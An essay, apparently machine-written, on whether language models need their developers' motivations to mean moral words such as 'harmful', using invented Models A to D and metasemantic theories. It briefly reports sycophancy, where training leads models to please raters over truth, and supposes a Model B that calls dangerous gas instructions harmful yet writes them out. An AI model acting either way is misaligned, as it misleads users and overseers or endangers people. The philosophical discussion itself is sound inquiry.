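# Must language models share their developers' motivations to use moral words competently?

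## What the question asks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, regularly call requests harmful, plans unfair and outcomes good. Their developers use the same moral words in documents written to steer the models' behaviour. Philosophers call such words normative terms, meaning words that people use to evaluate something or to guide action. They have long argued about what a speaker needs in order to mean the same thing by such a word as other people do. One answer is that the speaker has to care about roughly the same things. If that is right, a model that doesn't share its developers' motivations doesn't mean what they mean by moral words, even if it uses them fluently.

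Suppose a user asks Claude, a model made by Anthropic, for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home. The model declines and writes that the instructions would be harmful. The user, who is working on a thriller, agrees that they would be harmful in the wrong hands and settles for a vaguer scene. The exchange is invented, but the request comes from *Claude’s Constitution*, where Anthropic sets out how it wants the model to behave. Anthropic describes it as a request for "more unambiguously harmful information". But if a user asks which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, Anthropic thinks the model can probably answer, because most people who ask that are probably curious or worried about safety.

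The developer, user and model have all applied "harmful" to the same request, but they may not mean the same thing by it. The user was presumably thinking of people choking. Anthropic's list of harms it worries about includes physical, psychological and financial harm to people, but also reputational, legal and political harm to Anthropic, which few thriller writers would have in mind. The model might be using the word in either of these senses, or only applying it to requests with wording that tends to get refusals. What would make all three uses of the word have the same meaning?

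The answer matters in practice. If the user had replied "no, that isn't harmful", the reply would have contradicted the model only if both meant the same thing by "harmful". Otherwise they would have been talking past each other, and a developer who tried to correct the model's view of what is harmful would have the same problem.

### How a model comes by the word

A language model is trained on text containing the word "harmful" long before anyone gives it a policy. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including prose in various languages, software code and synthetic text. Nobody supplies a definition of "harmful" at this stage, but the network gets better at predicting how writers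 go on after the word, whether they were writing warning labels or arguing about free speech. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar holds that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding this way. He also finds it puzzling that they learn good moral reasoning from text that contains so much bad moral reasoning.

Developers usually introduce written principles after that. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one influential procedure, constitutional AI, in 2022, and *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) sketches its steps. The developers collect prompts that often draw harmful responses from a model trained only to be helpful. A model then criticises and revises those responses using a written list of principles, the constitution. The developers pair each prompt with its revised response and use the pairs as training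 data.

The principles themselves rely on the word "harm". A generic constitution of this type, which *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reproduces, instructs the assistant to select whichever response is "comparatively less harmful", even if none is ideal. It names kinds of harm (physical, psychological, social and moral), but "moral harm" doesn't much help a reader who doesn't already know what counts as harm. The model doing the revising has to apply the word with whatever grasp of it earlier training has produced, so developers teach the word largely by using it.

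In the remaining step, people compare answers and mark the better one, or another model does so in their place. Developers typically train a scoring model on those comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes the version with human raters and a known side effect, sycophancy, in which training that encourages answers matching users' beliefs leads models to produce what appeals to evaluators over what is true. This matters for the question about meaning because a rating rewards an answer regardless of what produced it. A model that has absorbed the raters' standard for "harmful" can earn the same score as one that has merely become good at pleasing them.

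Another question is whose meaning the training passes on. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, points out that "harmless" means different things to different groups. It calls it "moral compression" when an institution turns many moral languages and local disagreements into one portable principle, label or score. Developers feed the compressed version into training, though the disagreements remain in the pretraining text.

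### Applying the developers' standards and caring as they do

"Sharing the developers' motivations" can mean two quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

It can mean applying the developers' criteria, the often implicit standards by which they decide what a word applies to. Developers have written some of these down. Anthropic lists factors that affect how much weight a potential harm should get, including its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and whether the information is freely available anyway. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, found that harmlessness mainly comes down to a list of things to prevent, such as toxic language, violent or sexual content, illegal activity, cyber attacks and unqualified advice. OpenAI's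 *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults that they can. A hard rule prohibits helping with a bomb, for example, while a user who asks for a comic roasting can generally override the default policy against abuse.

Much of this, though, is policy about what to do, and only indirectly a standard for applying the word "harmful". For example, a user's consent to a risk changes whether the model should help, but the user may still come to harm. Anthropic declines to define its ethical vocabulary. When it uses an ethical term without specifying further, it generally intends the term to mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context". So even a model that followed every written rule might not share the developers' criteria for the word.

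"Sharing motivations" can also mean being moved as the developers are, or as they hope the model will be. Anthropic asks for this too. It defines "good values" as "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them, and explicitly not as a fixed set of correct values. People can easily share motivations in one sense without the other. A content moderator can enforce a harm policy to the letter only for the wages, while a nurse who thinks half of that policy is misguided may care about exactly what its authors cared about.

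A model's motivation here means a standing tendency to act in line with a judgement, which an observer infers from behaviour. The term does not imply feeling. A model is motivated in this sense if classing an action as harmful makes it less likely to take that action, including in settings where nobody has asked for its moral opinion. Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, think that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, so they see this link as more than a desirable feature to train in.

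### Meaning a word, applying it well and being guided by it

"Competently" is ambiguous as well, as an example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows. A user tells an assistant to clean up their desktop, and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant may have misunderstood "clean up" to mean "erase". It may have understood the phrase but misjudged which files the user could spare. Or it may have judged correctly that the user would hate to lose the files and deleted them anyway. The repair would be to explain the phrase in the first case, improve the assistant's judgement in the second, and change what it does with its judgements in the third.

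Semantic competence is whatever makes a speaker count as using a word with its standard meaning. Moral competence is the ability to reach morally appropriate judgements or actions on the basis of morally relevant considerations, which takes more than knowing what moral words mean. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with researchers at Google DeepMind on how to test for moral competence, contrasts it with moral performance in the UAB Reporter (2026). A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if those outputs also rest on the considerations that matter. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when a surprise party is at stake, so a competent model would take the party into account but not the day of the week. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem", from May's co-authors Haas and colleagues,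 for the worry that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning with no stable commitments underneath.

Researchers disagree about how much moral competence includes, and MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review, finds the same disagreement built into the benchmarks. The main dispute is whether being moved belongs in the definition:

- Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Yet the five abilities they test are all abilities of judgement: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent verdict, and noticing when information is missing.
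- *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term mainly for identifying and evaluating moral considerations and producing judgements that fit the context. It also describes a stronger sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and denies that current models have moral competence in that sense.
- Lazar splits the ability in two. Analytical competence is recognising and understanding reasons, and practical competence is being disposed to act on them. He thinks each can occur without the other, since a person may know the right thing and be disinclined to do it, or be hopeless at moral reasoning and reliably do the right thing anyway.

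None of these definitions covers what it takes to mean "harmful" by "harmful", and evidence of moral competence is not direct evidence of meaning. Physicians who bled feverish patients were badly wrong about what was harmful, but only because they meant harmful by the word. If they had meant something else, what they said might have been true. Conversely, a guide dog that stops its owner at the kerb reliably does the right thing without having a word for danger.

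What a speaker means by a word can't be wholly independent of how they apply it. If someone applied "harmful" only to furniture, and kept doing so after every explanation, we would naturally conclude that they meant something else by it. One of the main disagreements among theories of meaning is over how much a speaker can misapply a word and still mean the same thing by it.

### What a theory of meaning has to explain

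This question belongs to metasemantics, the theory of what gives a word or thought its meaning. If a semantic theory states that "harmful" picks out a certain property, a metasemantic theory explains what about speakers, their surroundings or their history attaches the word to that property rather than another.

In *Metasemantics and Metaethics*, Laura and François Schroeter imagine a foreign language with a normative predicate, "nuba", and set two tasks for a theory of its meaning. The theory must explain what makes someone competent with that meaning, specifically enough to distinguish it from every other meaning. It must also explain how competent use gives the word its particular semantic content, which is the contribution the word makes to a correct interpretation of a sentence. That content need not be a property, since on some views normative words serve to express the speaker's attitude.

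Meaning, as the Schroeters use the term, is finer-grained than content. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so they may have the same content, but a speaker can understand both without realising that they name the same planet. The names differ in meaning because each goes with a different way of grasping what it stands for. But competence with the same meaning guarantees the same content, so everyone competent with "nuba" expresses the same content by it, whatever else they believe or want.

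This guarantee leads to a rule that the Schroeters call the linking constraint. A theory of how a word gets its content may appeal only to facts that figure in the conditions for competence, because a disposition that some competent speakers lack cannot fix the content that all of them share.

Given this constraint, if "harmful" gets its content partly from speakers' being moved to avoid what they call harmful, then a language model with no such tendency is not competent with the word. If an unmoved speaker can be fully competent, then motivation is not part of what gives the word its content for anyone, and the content must come from something else. The same argument applies to criteria. A theorist can't say that the developers' exact standards fix what "harmful" means and also that people who use quite different standards share the meaning.

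The conditions for competence must therefore be rich enough to determine one content out of indefinitely many candidates, but thin enough that people who disagree bitterly about what is harmful, or who change their minds about it, still share a meaning. On the matching model, speakers share a meaning only if their reference-fixing criteria are the same, so sharing a meaning depends mostly on what is inside each speaker. On the Schroeters' own connectedness model, it depends more on the links between speakers' uses in one continuing practice.

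### Four invented models

Real systems differ in many ways at once, so they are poor tests of a theory. The four models below are invented, and each has a few stipulated features. The test cases are 100 requests that the developers have sorted into harmful and not harmful.

- Model A agrees with its developers on 100 of the 100 cases, and it avoids doing what it calls harmful.
- Model B gives the same 100 verdicts and has no tendency to avoid what it calls harmful. If a user asks for the gas instructions, B labels them harmful and then writes them out, as readily as it would write out a recipe for soup.
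- Model C differs from its developers on 15 of the 100 cases. It treats correction and counterexamples as bearing on the question of what is harmful.
- Model D has all of Model A's dispositions, but it arose with no causal link to human language.

A, B and C learned their words through the training described above. B doesn't seek out harm, but calling something harmful makes no difference to what it does next. C, like A, steers away from what it calls harmful. One of C's 15 disagreements might concern a user who wants advice on climbing without ropes. C calls the advice harmful, but the developers don't, because they give weight to people's right to take risks with their own lives. If the user then points out that C has never objected to giving advice about motorcycles, C may withdraw its verdict or argue that the cases differ, but it won't dismiss the point by replying that this is just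 how it uses the word.

A's perfect agreement doesn't prove that it uses its developers' criteria, since two ways of weighing severity against probability could agree on 100 cases and differ on the next. C's 15 disagreements don't prove that its criteria are different, either. C might share the developers' criteria exactly but have false beliefs about, say, how dangerous a certain chemical is.

Model D is a deliberately far-fetched case in which some random physical process assembles a computer running an exact copy of Model A, with no human text, developer or rater anywhere in its history. Schroeter and Schroeter discuss a similar case involving a perfect duplicate of a person on a duplicate planet across the galaxy. D is useful because some theories give a word's history a large role in determining its meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) discusses one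 such view, from Mandelkern and Linzen, on which a speaker's word has its conventional meaning if the speaker acquired it from a community with a history of using it that way. A acquired "harmful" from such a community, at least through its training text, while D acquired it from nobody. The comparison is clearest at D's first reply, because later conversation with people would start to give D a history with their words.

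## The case that speakers must share criteria

If someone asks what you mean by "harmful", you will probably try to say what makes something harmful, perhaps that it injures people or leaves them worse off. If another speaker calls the same things harmful for the same reasons, it's natural to think that you both mean the same thing by the word. The matching model develops this thought into a theory, on which a language model means what its developers mean by "harmful" only if it applies the word by the same standard as they do.

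In *Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2016) define the shared-criteria view exactly, although they favour a rival. On their definition, two uses of a word express the same concept if and only if they have exactly the same reference-fixing criterion, which is whatever in the speaker would ultimately settle what the word applies to. (The definition excludes words like "here" and "I", whose reference varies with the speaker.) A speaker's criterion for "harmful" would be revealed by her verdicts on all possible situations, if each were fully described to her without that word and she could reflect on it as long and as well as anyone could. She needn't be able to state her criterion, since it might consist of a set of typical examples, a weighting of features or a habit of drawing certain inferences.

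If two speakers share a criterion for a word, and that criterion settles what the word refers to in every situation, then they must be referring to the same thing. This explains how a user and a model can really contradict each other about whether a request is harmful.

The matching model also explains how speakers can reason together. Suppose the developers' rule is "if a request is harmful, decline it", and the language model judges that a particular request is harmful. The conclusion that it should decline follows only if "harmful" means the same in the rule and in the judgement. If it doesn't, the reasoning is invalid, but probably nobody would notice, because the two uses would seem obviously to be about the same thing. Schroeter and Schroeter call this impression apparent de jure sameness. The matching model is meant to explain both the impression and why we can usually trust it.

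### From definitions to folk morality

Simple descriptivism, the most basic version of the view, holds that a competent speaker implicitly knows a description that a thing must satisfy for the word to apply. "Aristotle", for example, might mean "the last great philosopher of antiquity". Philosophers attacked this view in the 1970s and 1980s. If Aristotle had died as a child, he would still have been Aristotle, but not a great philosopher. People can also use "gold" competently without a foolproof test for gold. Similarly, parents who painted nurseries with lead paint knew what "harmful" meant, but no description they knew would have told them that the paint was harmful.

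Neo-descriptivists reply that a criterion may settle what a word refers to only in combination with facts about the speaker's surroundings. As Schroeter and Schroeter explain it, someone who knows no chemistry can still have a conditional criterion for "water": if the liquid in the local rivers and lakes is H2O, water is H2O, and if it is some other compound, water is that compound. Similarly, the parents' criterion for "harmful" might have been something like "damages people's health", with toxicology determining which things meet it. This makes the theory hard to refute by counterexample. If a speaker, after learning all the facts and reflecting ideally, would judge that her word referred to lead paint all along, the theory counts that judgement as part of her criterion.

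Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, work this out for moral words. They think that moral words get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, the loose theory of right and wrong that ordinary people already hold. It has three types of clause:

- Input clauses link non-moral descriptions to moral ones. Killing is typically wrong, for example.
- Internal role clauses link moral descriptions to each other. van Roojen, in *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit*, gives the example that a fair outcome is, other things being equal, better than an unfair one.
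- Output clauses link moral beliefs to behaviour. People who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Jackson and Pettit use a technique from the philosophy of science to define each moral word by its place in this theory. Take a toy theory with three clauses: poisoning people is usually harmful, harmful acts are wrong unless the person affected agreed to them, and people who think an act wrong tend not to do it. Now replace "harmful" with X and "wrong" with Y. The theory becomes the claim that there are two properties, X and Y, such that poisoning people usually has X, acts with X also have Y unless the person affected agreed to them, and people who think an act has Y tend not to do it. To be harmful is to have the property in the X position. For the whole of folk morality, written T, with n moral terms of which "rightness" is the i-th, the definition of "right"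 is:

y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

No moral word appears on the right-hand side of the definitions, but each definition now involves the entire theory. If one developer drops the clause about agreement from the toy theory and another keeps it, they attach different criteria to "harmful" as well as to "wrong".

Jackson and Pettit's main argument for the theory is based on how people argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness overall, object that it would sometimes permit punishing the innocent, that it requires people always to do what is best however great the burden, and that nobody could live up to it. These objections concern an input clause, an internal role clause and an output clause, respectively. If utilitarians could answer all such objections to everyone's satisfaction, there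 would be nothing left to argue about. Jackson and Pettit conclude that moral words must get their meanings from such clauses.

An opponent could accept the description of the debate but reject the conclusion. Once a detective has explained all the fingerprints and alibis, there may likewise be nothing left to argue about, but "guilty" doesn't mean "fits the fingerprints and alibis". Similarly, the clauses might be our evidence about what is right without determining what "right" means. Jackson and Pettit would then ask what does determine it. They don't think intending to mean what other people mean is enough, because people can fail to do what they intend, and because that intention leaves open what everyone means.

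Christopher Peacocke's version seems to ask for less agreement. As Schroeter and Schroeter describe it, to be competent with moral words is to be disposed to reason in accordance with a set of core moral principles. These principles are a priori, meaning that their justification doesn't depend on experience, and together with the facts of a case they must be able to justify applying the word. The account is part of a broader theory of rational thought. In *The Realm of Reason*, a review of Peacocke's book of that name, Neta explains that for Peacocke a thinker is entitled to move from one thought to another only if the nature of those thoughts guarantees that the move is reliable. So perhaps anyone who has the concept of harm may move from "this would leave him in agony" to "this would harm him", other things being equal. Neta doubts that such entitlements have to be knowable a priori, and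 asks why we couldn't learn about them from experience.

### When competent speakers disagree

The main objection to all these versions is that competent speakers disagree about so much. The theory does allow for some disagreement. Two developers might disagree about whether a cleaning product is harmful, and the only reason might be that one has read a newer toxicology report. Jackson and Pettit similarly point out that people can disagree about which substances are poisonous, provided they agree on what it takes to be poisonous.

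But people often disagree about morality even when they agree on the facts. Suppose two developers both know how often people who climb without ropes fall. One thinks advice on the sport isn't harmful, because climbers take the risk willingly. The other thinks it is harmful, but that climbers are entitled to the advice anyway. If further reflection wouldn't lead them to agree, they have different criteria, so on the matching model they have different concepts. When one says "this is harmful" and the other says "no, it isn't", they may both be right.

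This would be hard to confine to a few awkward cases. Schroeter and Schroeter point out that people can, it seems, be competent with "right" and still disagree about any particular application of the word or any general criterion for applying it. On the matching model, a team of fifty developers might therefore have dozens of concepts of harm, and a language model couldn't share its developers' meaning because they wouldn't have a single meaning to share. The same problem arises for one person over time. If the first developer hears a good argument and decides that consent has nothing to do with harm, we'd normally say that she has changed her mind about what is harmful. But on the matching model, if the argument changed her criterion, she now has a different concept, and her new belief doesn't contradict her old one.

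It isn't clear that Peacocke's core principles avoid this problem. If the core includes a principle about consent, the two developers don't share a concept. If it doesn't, they may share one, but the core might not be enough to settle whether the climbing advice is harmful, even for someone who knows all the facts. The linking constraint rules out filling the gap with further principles that only some competent speakers accept.

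Some philosophers accept that apparent opponents mean different things. According to *Defining Normativity* (2025), Derek Parfit claimed that many philosophers who seemed to disagree with him about the nature of normativity must have meant something different by their terms and been talking about something else. *Defining Normativity* also raises the obvious worry that this rules out substantive disagreement too quickly.

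Defenders of the matching model can reply, more hopefully, that people's criteria differ less than they seem to. Ordinary moral opinion contains prejudices and inconsistencies that people would drop if they thought hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call what would remain "mature folk morality", and they are optimistic that everyone's opinions would converge on it. As evidence, they note that people who write books on ethics presumably expect to persuade somebody. If opinions would converge, the two developers might share a concept, since a speaker's criterion depends on the verdicts she would reach after ideal reflection, whatever she says now.

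That seems like weak evidence. Authors can hope to persuade some readers without thinking that everyone would eventually agree, and Schroeter and Schroeter report that sceptics see no good empirical reason to expect ideal convergence. Even if everyone would converge, whether the developers contradict each other today would depend on the outcome of reflection that neither has carried out or ever will. Yet they can know without that reflection that they are talking about the same thing. The matching model was supposed to explain why sameness of meaning seems so obvious, but if sameness of meaning depended on ideal convergence, hardly anyone could check it.

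Jackson and Pettit also offer a pessimistic reply. Perhaps reflection would leave several consistent moral theories that overlap a great deal, so that people's moral words have similar but not identical meanings. They think people could still disagree substantively on many issues, though on others the disagreement would be merely verbal. They consider this a significant drawback that we may have to accept.

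Speakers who use a word in similar senses may be able to contradict each other in some cases but not in others. Suppose one developer uses "harmful" broadly, for anything that injures people, and another uses it narrowly, for anything that injures people who haven't agreed to the risk. Everything harmful in the narrow sense is also harmful in the broad sense, so if the first developer says that a request isn't harmful and the second says that it is, they can't both be right. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, give a parallel example: John can't be tall for a basketball player if he isn't tall for a philosopher. But if the first developer says that a request is harmful and the second says that it isn't, both can be right, as with the climbing advice. Similar meanings work well for the cases that everyone agrees on but tend to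 fail for the contested ones, where people most need to be able to contradict each other.

Plunkett and Sundell question whether disagreement requires shared meaning. They start from a story by the philosopher R.M. Hare, which uses a stereotype they disown. A missionary meets islanders who, like him, use "good" as a general term of praise, but apply it to people who collect a lot of scalps. The missionary and the islanders clearly disagree, and Hare inferred that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell think this inference is mistaken, because people can disagree without literally contradicting each other. In what they call a metalinguistic negotiation, each speaker uses a word in their own way and thereby argues, usually without saying so, that people ought to use it that way.

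This account plausibly describes some disputes among developers. If two of them are drafting a policy on which the model declines anything "harmful", a lot depends on which concept they attach to the word, and they could easily argue about that by arguing over whether climbing advice is harmful. Plunkett and Sundell don't claim that any particular class of moral disputes has to work this way, only that the explanation works well often enough that disagreement alone doesn't establish shared meaning. So the two developers' disagreement doesn't by itself refute the matching model.

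Metalinguistic negotiation helps to explain disagreement, but it doesn't solve the problem about reasoning. The developers' rule is "if a request is harmful, decline it". If the model judges that a request is harmful, but its concept of harmful differs from the concept in the rule, it doesn't follow from the rule and the judgement that the model should decline. The parties might have a worthwhile argument about which concept to use, but that wouldn't make the inference valid. A strict matching theorist who relies on metalinguistic negotiation therefore has to say that much of what looks like valid reasoning between people, and between people and models, is invalid.

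### Deferring to the developers

Deference offers a simpler way to tie a model's use of "harmful" to its developers' use. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still referred to elms. Part of his explanation was that ordinary speakers are disposed to defer to experts about which trees are elms. Defenders of the matching model can treat this deference as part of the speaker's criterion, so Putnam's criterion for "elm" might be "whatever satisfies the criteria that the experts associate with 'elm'". Similarly, a language model's criterion for "harmful" might be "whatever the developers count as harmful". Training that rewards a model for matching human raters' verdicts could plausibly produce something like this.

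A deferential criterion directs the speaker to the developers' standard, which then settles what is harmful. If the developers count injury and fraud as harmful, the model's word "harmful" covers both, even if the model cannot explain why they belong together. So the model and the developers refer to the same thing if the developers share a standard and the model defers to the right people.

On the matching model, though, the deferring language model and its developers still don't share a concept. If the same language model were at a company whose developers count a request as harmful only when it exposes the company to lawsuits, its word "harmful" would apply to legally risky requests. The original developers' standard would still pick out requests that lead to injury and fraud. Two criteria are different if they give different verdicts in any possible situation, even one that never comes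 about. Schroeter and Schroeter draw the same conclusion about Putnam and the tree experts: they both refer to elms, but on this theory they express different concepts by "elm". Their agreement is de facto, meaning that it depends on whom Putnam happens to defer to, whereas sharing a concept would guarantee it.

Jackson and Pettit accept this result. They give the example of someone who hears that a boxer lost on a "TKO" and has only a rough idea of what that is. He can agree that the boxer lost on whatever knowledgeable people mean by a TKO. But if he already gave the term the same meaning as they do, there would be no point in asking what a TKO is. Jackson and Pettit don't think this thin agreement is what we want in ethics, where we care about more than whether we accept the same sentences.

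Deference also requires a change in the definition. Tyler Burge imagined a patient, Bert, who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, and Bert would accept a doctor's correction. Bert has a counterpart who says the same thing about his own thigh, but whose community's doctors use "arthritis" for any rheumatoid ailment, so he needs no correction. The two have the same deferential criterion but refer to different conditions. Schroeter and Schroeter therefore add the requirement that the speakers' contexts be alike in the respects that matter to the criterion. Under the amended definition, two copies of a language model that defers to its developers share a concept if they have the same developers, but neither shares it with the developers.

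Deference also requires somebody who isn't deferring. Schroeter and Schroeter note that if a speaker defers to a group whose criterion depends on the speaker's own, the word's reference is never settled. If developers began to adjust their own standard to fit a language model's verdicts, while the model's standard was "whatever the developers count as harmful", neither standard would determine what "harmful" refers to.

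### What the view implies for Models A to D

To share its developers' concept, Model A must agree with them on every possible case after ideal reflection, not just on the 100 test cases. Agreement that comes merely from deferring to them doesn't count. If the developers would disagree with each other about case 101, A can share a concept with only some of them.

Model B gives the same verdicts as Model A, so if the criteria cover only what the word applies to, B meets them as well as A does. B could do worse if the criteria also include an output clause, about how applying the word affects what a speaker does, because calling something harmful has no effect on what B does. But a weak output clause might require only that B know how believing something is harmful tends to affect people.

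If one of Model C's 15 disagreements rests on a false belief about the facts, it doesn't count against a shared concept. The climbing case is harder. If C would withdraw its verdict after thinking through the comparison with motorcycles, the verdict is no evidence of a different criterion. But if C knew all the facts, reflected ideally and still called the advice harmful, the view that speakers must share criteria implies that C and the developers would have different concepts and wouldn't be contradicting each other. This seems wrong, because C responds to counterexamples as if the question were what is harmful, and if it kept its verdict, we would ordinarily take it to disagree with the developers about that question.

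Model D has all of model A's dispositions but none of its history. If A's criterion doesn't depend on A's surroundings, D has the same criterion, so from its first reply D shares whatever concept A shares with the developers. But if A's criterion is "whatever the people who trained me count as harmful", D has that criterion too, and its word "harmful" doesn't refer to anything because nobody trained D.

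## The case that speakers must share a motivation

Model B calls the gas instructions harmful and then writes them out, so an observer might reasonably wonder whether B understood its own remark. If meaning depended only on the standards a speaker applies, B would mean the same thing by "harmful" as Model A. But many philosophers think the special function of moral words is to help people decide what to do and to influence what others do. If so, a speaker whose moral words never serve this function may not understand them.

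Hare's story about a missionary and scalp-collecting islanders shows why this idea is attractive. When an islander calls a scalp collector good, the missionary will certainly object, because the islander is recommending the collector as an example to follow. If "good" only described people, the two would be describing different features, and neither would have any reason to object to what the other said. For Hare, the word means the same thing on both sides because both use it to commend people.

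In the 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a more controlled version of the story, called Moral Twin Earth. Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Twin Earth is as much like Earth as possible. Its inhabitants use "right" and "obligatory" to reason about people's well-being. They normally tend to do what they call right, and they usually treat it as the most important consideration in deciding what to do.
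2. The two planets have different folk moral theories. On Earth's theory, what matters most is how an act turns out, while Twin Earth's gives more weight to duties. The theories still overlap a good deal.
3. If Jackson and Pettit are right about how moral words get their meanings, "obligatory" picks out one property on Earth and a different one on Twin Earth.
4. A visitor from Earth says that giving to charity is obligatory, and a Twin Earthling replies that it isn't. Given step 3, both may be right.
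5. But they seem to disagree about charity, and not just about a word.

Horgan and Timmons conclude that the words mean the same thing on both planets, so the theory behind step 3 must be wrong. They use the same kind of argument against causal theories. Eklund explains in *Normative Concepts* that, on these theories, "good" refers to whatever property has the right causal connection to people's use of the word.

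For comparison, Elliott and Isserow imagine that the Twin Earthlings called an act "right" only if it involved vigorous exercise, and thought that regularly doing "obligatory" things helped people lose fat and live longer. We'd think that they were using our moral words to talk about fitness, not that they disagreed with us about charity.

### How much Moral Twin Earth proves

The argument depends on our impression that the visitor and the Twin Earthling disagree. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that such impressions are not evidence about what moral words mean. Linguists have good reason to consult competent English speakers about English, because those speakers know a lot about how to use it. But nobody has learned Twin English, the language of an imaginary planet, and knowing English doesn't qualify anyone to translate it. This objection seems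 to apply to Hare's imaginary islanders too. It is weaker against our judgements about language models, because people do talk to them in English, although a model's fluency could easily mislead us about what its words mean.

Other critics trust the impression of disagreement even less. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) advises philosophers who identify moral properties with natural ones simply to accept that the two speakers don't disagree.

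Elliott and Isserow think the speakers probably disagree, but that this doesn't show they mean the same thing by "obligatory". Suppose a match is due to start when it next rains. One player sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will start soon. The other replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but the second player has still expressed disagreement with the first.

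They think something similar happens with charity. People on both planets believe that their obligations give them especially weighty reasons to act, distinct from reasons of self-interest. So the visitor from Earth presumably believes that people ought, all things considered, to give to charity unless they have strong selfish reasons not to, and the Twin Earthling presumably denies this. The two really disagree, even if "obligatory" means different things on their planets. Similarly, two developers with different concepts of harm might both think that harm is a strong reason to decline a request, and so disagree about whether to decline a particular request.

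This reply works only if "ought, all things considered" means the same on both planets. Elliott and Isserow argue that people can have this concept without having any moral concepts, since even a society of purely selfish traders could use it to weigh their reasons. But that doesn't guarantee that two societies would use it for the same property. Eklund imagines a community with a counterpart of "ought" that guides action just as ours does but stands for a different property. If that is possible, the same problem arises for "ought", and Elliott and Isserow haven't solved it.

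There is also some doubt about what produces the impression of disagreement. Like us, the Twin Earthlings tend to do what they call right, but they also use the word to reason about people's well-being and apply it to many of the same acts as we do. The fitness enthusiasts differ from us in all these ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the link to action produces the impression.

Even if action-guiding use is what matters, the story supports only the claim that sharing that use is enough for sharing a meaning. To show that Model B doesn't mean what its developers mean, we'd need an argument that sharing it is also necessary.

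### Three ways to connect moral words with motivation

Philosophers have made at least three claims about this link, and each gives motivation more work to do than the one before:

- Motivational internalism is a claim about judgement: making a moral judgement sincerely necessarily brings some motivation. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, asks us to imagine persuading a friend on election day that he ought to vote. He agrees, says that he doesn't see why that gives him any motive to vote, and goes home to bed. Most of us would be baffled.
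- Expressivism is a claim about meaning. Expressivists think that moral words basically serve to express attitudes such as approval, or a commitment to acting and feeling in certain ways, as "hooray" expresses delight.
- Referential Normativity is a claim about reference, and Eklund gave it its name. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, quote his definition: if two words are "conventionally associated with the same normative role", they thereby have the same reference. A word's normative role is the part it plays in deliberation, motivation, emotion and action.

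Someone can accept one of these claims without the others. An internalist might think that moral words describe facts and that recognising those facts always motivates people. Eklund points out that a theory of normative role needn't include motivation, since the role might be something else, such as settling what to do.

None of the three requires a speaker to have the developers' particular motives. Suppose one developer wants to withhold the gas instructions because she pictures people choking, another because he thinks he has a duty to strangers, and a third because she believes God forbids helping poisoners. All three can sincerely judge that it would be wrong to provide the instructions, express opposition to it, and use "wrong" to guide their decisions. At most, a language model would need a motive of the right kind or a word with the right role. A developer who thinks only about lawsuits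 is a more doubtful case, because he would withhold the instructions whether or not he thought it wrong to provide them.

Internalism also requires only some motivation to act on a moral judgement, and other motives can outweigh it. A model that called a request wrong, hesitated, tried to talk the user out of it and eventually gave in could still have made a sincere moral judgement.

Whether speakers must share a motivation also depends on the word. McPherson (2016), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, describes someone who has concluded that morality requires her to stay and help, while self-interest favours taking the money and running. She then asks what she ought to do. She can't be asking what she morally ought to do, because she thinks she already knows that. McPherson calls the concept she is using the practical "ought", and thinks it is distinctive because it settles what to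 do. The link with action is presumably tightest for this concept. It is looser for "morally ought", and looser still for "harmful", since a poisoner who chooses arsenic because it is harmful means the same thing by the word as the rest of us.

So when B calls the instructions harmful and provides them anyway, that isn't much evidence that it misunderstands "harmful". To test the motivational claims fairly, we can assume that B treats "wrong" the same way, saying that it would be wrong to answer and then answering.

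### Speakers who don't care

If internalism is true, Model B isn't sincerely judging that answering would be wrong. Models A, C and D meet the internalist's condition because each tends to avoid what it calls wrong. They meet it even though C disagrees with its developers and D lacks a history.

The standard objection is that people seem able to make moral judgements without caring about them. Philosophers call such people amoralists. Bromwich gives everyday examples, including a bully who readily admits that he shouldn't taunt his classmate, and a mother with postnatal depression who believes that it's wrong to neglect her baby but can't bring herself to keep to regular feeds. The philosopher Richard Joyce gives a more extreme example, in which Eugenie, a well-brought-up girl, falls in with sadistic libertines. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is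 now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. Joyce thinks that her motives have changed but that she uses the words as competently as before.

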